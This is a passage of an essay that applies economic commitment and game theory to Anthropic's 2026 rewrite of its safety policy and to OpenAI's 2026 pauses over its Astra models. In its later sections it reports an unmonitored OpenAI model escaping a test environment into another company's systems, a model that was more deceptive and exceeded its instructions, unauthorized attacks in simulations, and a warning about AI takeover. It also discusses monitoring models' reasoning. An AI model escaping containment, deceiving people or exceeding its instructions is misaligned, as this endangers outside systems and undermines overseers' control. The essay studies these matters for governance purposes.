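Prospective employees seem to have the most influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. A developer that dropped such a practice would presumably lose some of these recruits, but Amodei gives no figures, and his account makes his company look good. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, is more cautious in an exchange reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says the safety policy played "some role" in recruiting people worried about AI, but less than the impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities.

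Customers seem more likely to punish a developer for caution than for setting aside its safety policy. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic when OpenAI held back a model in September 2026. Most customers can tell at once whether a model is better, but few can judge its safeguards.

Setting aside a voluntary safety policy has few legal consequences for Anthropic and OpenAI, because they keep their legal duties in separate documents. Board approval doesn't seem to have been a serious obstacle to Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 either. Thomas says that many staff had been able to see similar drafts for at least three months, and thezvi was told that the board approved the changes only "very recently". Semafor reported that one board member publicly defended the rewrite as better than "tying [ourselves] to the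 mast". A board that agrees with management shares in the decision, so it can hardly act as an audience that would penalize management for abandoning a commitment.

### The cheapest way out

A developer that wants to do less than its policy requires can use an override, if the policy has one. It can also amend the policy, or reinterpret it, for example by judging that a new model falls just short of a threshold. The economic models treat the price of breaking a rule as a single number. If several routes lead to the same result, a developer will take the cheapest, so the effective price is

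c = min(c₁, c₂, c₃)

where c₁ is the cost of an override, c₂ of an amendment and c₃ of a reinterpretation. Suppose these are 8, 5 and 2. The developer will then depart from the rule whenever doing so is worth more than 2. Adding conditions that double the cost of the override to 16 changes nothing, although outsiders might think the rule had become much stricter.

A reinterpretation of the policy covers only one model and becomes harder to defend as models move further past the threshold, while an amendment also covers later models. If reinterpreting costs 2 for the first model and 4 for the next, a company that expects to do both would do better to amend the policy once for 5 than to spend 6 in total. Germany faced a similar choice between declaring an emergency every year and changing its constitution.

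In principle, Anthropic could override, reinterpret or amend its safety policy. The override, a footnote to the policy, applied only if there was a careless rival. By early 2026 Anthropic was arguably in the lead, so it might have had no such rival to point to. As for reinterpretation, thezvi thinks Anthropic was mostly relying on it already, because its decision to release its model Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to rest on finding its own arguments reasonable. An amendment needed a board vote and a published explanation.

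Anthropic chose to amend its policy, as this reasoning predicts for a company that expects its difficulty to last. But a company that simply wanted to be honest would have done the same. Even critics of the amendment thought announcing the change early was better than quietly breaking the old policy later. One case isn't enough to tell the two motives apart. Nobody has measured the three costs.

### Why Anthropic changed its policy

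Anthropic argues that the risk of an AI catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do. If one stops to build better safeguards while the others carry on, the world may gain very little, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and its influence over what other companies and governments regard as normal. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models.

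Suppose a careful developer adds 1 unit of risk a year and each of two rivals adds 3. If the careful developer stops and its rivals behave as before, the total falls from 7 to 6. But if each rival becomes riskier by more than half a unit, perhaps because it no longer has a careful competitor to match, the total rises above 7. Anthropic's case depends on its having at least that much influence over its rivals.

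The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher capability threshold, because reaching one would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, include this among Anthropic's main justifications. Oh and Garfinkel describe the same problem for a central bank that gains by misreporting its forecast.

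Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds that nobody knew enough in 2023 to choose binding commitments wisely. He says the strongest level of protection against model theft, meant to stop the most capable states, isn't currently achievable. If a promise requires something impossible, a company that keeps it has to stop indefinitely, whatever its rivals do. Thomas makes the related point that precise thresholds proved extremely hard to write sensibly years in advance. Flood and Isard said much the same about financial panics.

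Anthropic also misjudged the politics. It meant its early policy to show that such commitments worked, so that governments would write them into law. Sam Bowman, another employee, said the environment for policy and coordination had turned out less promising than the company expected. California and New York required developers to have safety frameworks, but neither required a pause.

Williams and Freund, who study AI governance, were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. They see three options for Anthropic. The first was to keep the promise and fall behind. The second was to keep it but use the escape clause, which would have tempted Anthropic to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The third, which they prefer, was to drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard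 already in place.

### Did the promise lose its value?

Critics reply that a promise is useful only if it holds when it is hard to keep. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk, told Anthropic's staff that people want commitments so that they can rely on them when conditions are unfavourable. Anthropic cited competition, which was the most predictable of those conditions.

The critics also have evidence that people relied on the promise. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a doubter that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and that anyone who missed them could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Thomas, who supports the new version, concedes that he and colleagues made the commitments sound much firmer than they were, and that this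 deserves criticism. In Anthropic's defence, the policy always stated that the company could revise it, and the escape clause made every commitment conditional.

According to thezvi, the new policy also goes further than the old exception by letting Anthropic pass a threshold before any rival does, even if doing so adds substantially to the risk. Chris Painter of METR, which evaluates AI models, worries that without the thresholds, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

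Many critics didn't want Anthropic to keep its promise. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought abandoning it was right, but said a company that breaks a promise should still be held to account. This is close to Halac and Yared's result that society must impose the full penalty even when it suspects the emergency was real. By thezvi's account, Karnofsky instead treated the critics' anger as another reason to avoid hard commitments. But without that anger, nothing would enforce a voluntary promise.

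A company should lose less trust when it has a better excuse. Suppose outsiders think there is a 60% chance that a developer is dependable, meaning that it would keep a burdensome promise unless it had a very good reason not to, and that an undependable developer would rewrite its policy under competitive pressure 90% of the time. If a dependable developer would do so only 30% of the time, outsiders who see a rewrite should lower their estimate from 60% to 33%. If the excuse is so strong that even a dependable developer would rewrite its policy 80% of the time, they should lower it only to 57%. People who accept Anthropic's collective-action argument should therefore lose little trust in the company, and people who reject it should lose a lot. The reactions of Williams and Freund and of Habryka fit this pattern.

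### What happened after February

The visible punishment was mostly criticism. Newspapers reported that Anthropic had weakened its central safety promise, and some people who had defended the company said they would no longer take its statements at face value. Habryka had set up a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause, and the estimated chance fell to about zero. Neither Williams and Freund nor thezvi mentions anyone resigning over the change.

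By September, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI commercially, had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). It went public in November. Anthropic might have grown even faster under its old policy, but any penalty from customers or investors was too small to see.

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would treat the rewrite as permission to weaken their own policies. At least 11 companies had adopted similar policies since 2023. But OpenAI, at least, tightened its controls over the following months.

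On 30 November 2026 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, a step its critics had thought unlikely. The delay was mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as calling the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, the delay used up nearly half of it.

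Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable successors.

In April, thezvi had promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. The six-week delay may or may not count. It suggests that a developer can act carefully without a commitment, but because no rule required the delay, it can't restore the value of the old promise. Outsiders had no way to know beforehand that the company would wait, and learned of its choice only afterwards.

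### OpenAI's pauses over Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI, which had a published rule to keep, said it "cannot rule out" that its coming model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hard targets given only a broad goal. Every earlier OpenAI model had been at High or below. OpenAI stopped any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. In *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) thinks this may have been the first time a leading developer slowed down because of what its own model could do.

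On 18 August OpenAI went further, pausing about two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and putting its largest training run on hold. It also required constant monitoring of its most capable models during this kind of training, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On the same machines, a training run that used to take ten weeks would now take twelve. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety work. OpenAI made these changes after one of its unreleased models, which it had underestimated and was not monitoring, broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems.

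OpenAI confirmed GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating on 1 September. It had launched the model by 11 September, and demand was so heavy that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Before OpenAI let more of its own staff use Astra, the model had to pass an alignment test, and OpenAI monitored everything it did, including its written reasoning (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

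OpenAI then cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was more persistent than earlier ones in completing tasks, but also more deceptive and more likely to exceed its instructions. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The news came out on 28 September, a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference.

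| Decision | What the company gave up | Did a published policy require it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI halts some Astra work, 7 August | Work that did not meet the new controls | Yes, for a model that might be Critical |
| OpenAI slows training, 18 August | About two weeks of training, a delay to its largest run, and 20% more computing power for monitored training | In part |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | An October release | Unclear; OpenAI cited its own alignment standards |
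| Anthropic delays training, disclosed 30 November | At least six weeks | No |

These sacrifices were real but probably smaller than they first appear. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product, so OpenAI might have delayed GPT-6.1 for commercial reasons alone. It also planned to use the same underlying model for later versions, so most of its spending on training was not wasted. A careless release would have been unusually embarrassing that week, because AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

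OpenAI's standard was not obviously strict either. On the day the news came out, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was already selling, carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to hold back the newer model but finds it worrying that a private company makes such decisions at all.

The episode is better evidence about the temptation to override a safety policy than about the consequences of doing so, because OpenAI never tried to use its competitor clause. The company had just had a serious security failure and may have had little to gain from breaking the rule.

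### When each developer watches the other

Under a competitor clause, what a developer loses by setting aside its safety policy depends on what another developer does. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to keep or relax their safeguards. If both keep them, each earns 10. If only one relaxes, it gains 2 in speed and sales, while its rival falls to 4. If the rival then relaxes too, it regains 5. Any developer that relaxes also loses 3 in trust and staff. The table gives A's result first.

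| | B keeps | B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps | 10, 10 | 4, 9 |
| A relaxes | 9, 4 | 6, 6 |

If B keeps its safeguards, A does better by keeping its own, getting 10 rather than 9. If B relaxes, A does better by relaxing too, getting 6 rather than 4. Both keeping and both relaxing are therefore stable, but each developer is better off when both keep their safeguards. Which outcome occurs depends on expectations, as with Obstfeld's currency pegs, but here the expectations are a rival's.

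If A thinks there is a chance q that B will relax, keeping is worth 10 − 6q on average and relaxing is worth 9 − 3q, so A relaxes once q is above one third. Since developers can't see most of each other's safeguards, they could both relax even if neither wanted to.

A fixed penalty of 6 for relaxing would prevent the bad outcome in which both developers relax, because if B relaxed, A would get 3 by relaxing too and 4 by keeping its policy. A competitor clause that lowered the penalty from 6 to 1 when the rival had relaxed would make that outcome stable again, because A would then get 8 by relaxing.

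But if B is careless and will relax no matter what A does, the strict policy leaves A with 4 instead of the 8 it would get with the clause. Whether the public also gains from the clause depends on whether the careful developer makes the world safer by staying competitive. Anthropic's argument depends on the claim that it does.

The default also matters. If both developers had to keep their safeguards when in doubt, as under Anthropic's 2024 policy, and neither could see what the other was doing internally, they would start in the good outcome. Under a policy like version 3, no commitment would keep them there, and each would have to rely on the other's goodwill.

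These results hold only if the gain from relaxing alone is smaller than the price. If the gain were 4 instead of 2, with the price still at 3, a developer that relaxed alone would earn 11. Each developer would then relax whatever it expected the other to do, and both would end up with 6 instead of 10. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and better information about rivals does not solve it.

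### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

On 30 November 2026, the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI proposed a starting point for safety standards for all leading developers to share. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, whose authors include Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, accepts that competition drives progress and gives people choice. It also argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

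OpenAI had been moving towards this for months. At a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. Lehane called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed common measurements and incident reporting to make collective action easier.

In the two-developer example, a shared threshold is meant to get both developers to keep their safeguards. If A thought there was a 50% chance that B would relax its safeguards, A would relax too. If a common standard convinced A that the chance was only 20%, with the payoffs unchanged, keeping its safeguards would be worth 8.8 to A and relaxing them 8.4, so A would keep them. A common threshold would also settle some arguments about whether a rival's safeguards are "comparable", because both companies would use the same standard.

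This works only if developers can tell whether the others are complying. In September, Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, partly so they could check whether it was keeping its commitments. He compared them to bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. It has since begun working with such evaluators.

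Companies may also need the government's help to agree on a slower pace. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. And if the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary standard will fail however well they monitor each other. A law could then change the payoffs. In the original example, raising the total penalty for relaxing the standard to more than 5 would make keeping it the only stable outcome. Both companies say they want binding national rules. Lehane asked Congress to act before it adjourned, and Amodei wants any federal law to leave states free to be stricter.

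A standard written by the companies could still be too low. Two developers could agree on a weak threshold and both truthfully say that they are keeping the rule. Karpf doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, since its commercial incentives caused the problem.

### Where the economic theory fits badly

In the exchange-rate models, discretion is self-defeating because wage-setters anticipate how the government will use it. An AI developer faces no equivalent group. Even if everyone expects it to weaken its safeguards, it can still save money and release its model sooner by doing so. It therefore has less reason than a government to bind itself.

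If rivals expect a developer to relax its safety policy, they may relax theirs first, which removes much of the developer's advantage, as in the move from 10 to 6 in the example. Legislators can also react to expectations by writing stricter laws for companies they don't trust. These reactions are slower and less certain than a round of wage bargaining, so the argument for self-restraint is weaker here, but it still applies.

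A country can recover from the damage a devaluation does. Some AI harms might be permanent, and no later penalty would help. Suppose relaxing a safeguard adds a 0.1% chance of a disaster that does 100,000 units of harm to society. The expected harm is 100 units, but a company that considers only the criticism it is likely to face might count just 3. Averages may also be a poor guide when one possible outcome is a disaster from which no one could recover.

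The best approach is to make the decision to override harder, rather than to penalize the harm that follows. A required vote, an outside review or a waiting period takes effect before anyone knows how the override will turn out. Irreversibility also strengthens Haubrich and Ritter's argument for keeping options open, because a company that delays a release can still release the model later. But many overrides can be undone. For example, a developer can restore a filter on a model that runs on its own computers, though it can't recall a stolen copy.

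Outsiders also have difficulty confirming that a rival's safeguards are weak or that a model is dangerous. Central banks have private information too, and the theory's remedies for that include caps and paid checks. Embedded evaluators would be one form of check. In that theory, however, the decision-maker knows the truth. A developer can misjudge its own model, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026, and an honest report would then be wrong too. Auditors would therefore have to test the models directly, not only check what the company believes.

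Finally, a reputation is worth more the longer a company can benefit from it. Britain had decades to profit from returning to gold. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned AI systems might be capable of taking over much of the internet. If the most important decisions are that close, a company has few chances to rebuild trust and little time to benefit from it. If a good reputation is worth 1 unit a year, a company that loses it through a breach loses 20 units over twenty years but only 2 over two years.

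Developers often make smaller decisions. They release several models a year, and Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports, so outsiders can watch how a company behaves long before it faces its largest decision. Williams and Freund think Anthropic can regain trust by following through on its new policy. But a company may behave well in a series of small tests because they require little sacrifice. Outsiders can learn something from delays of two or six weeks about what a developer will give up, but much less about whether it would stop for a year while a rival went ahead.
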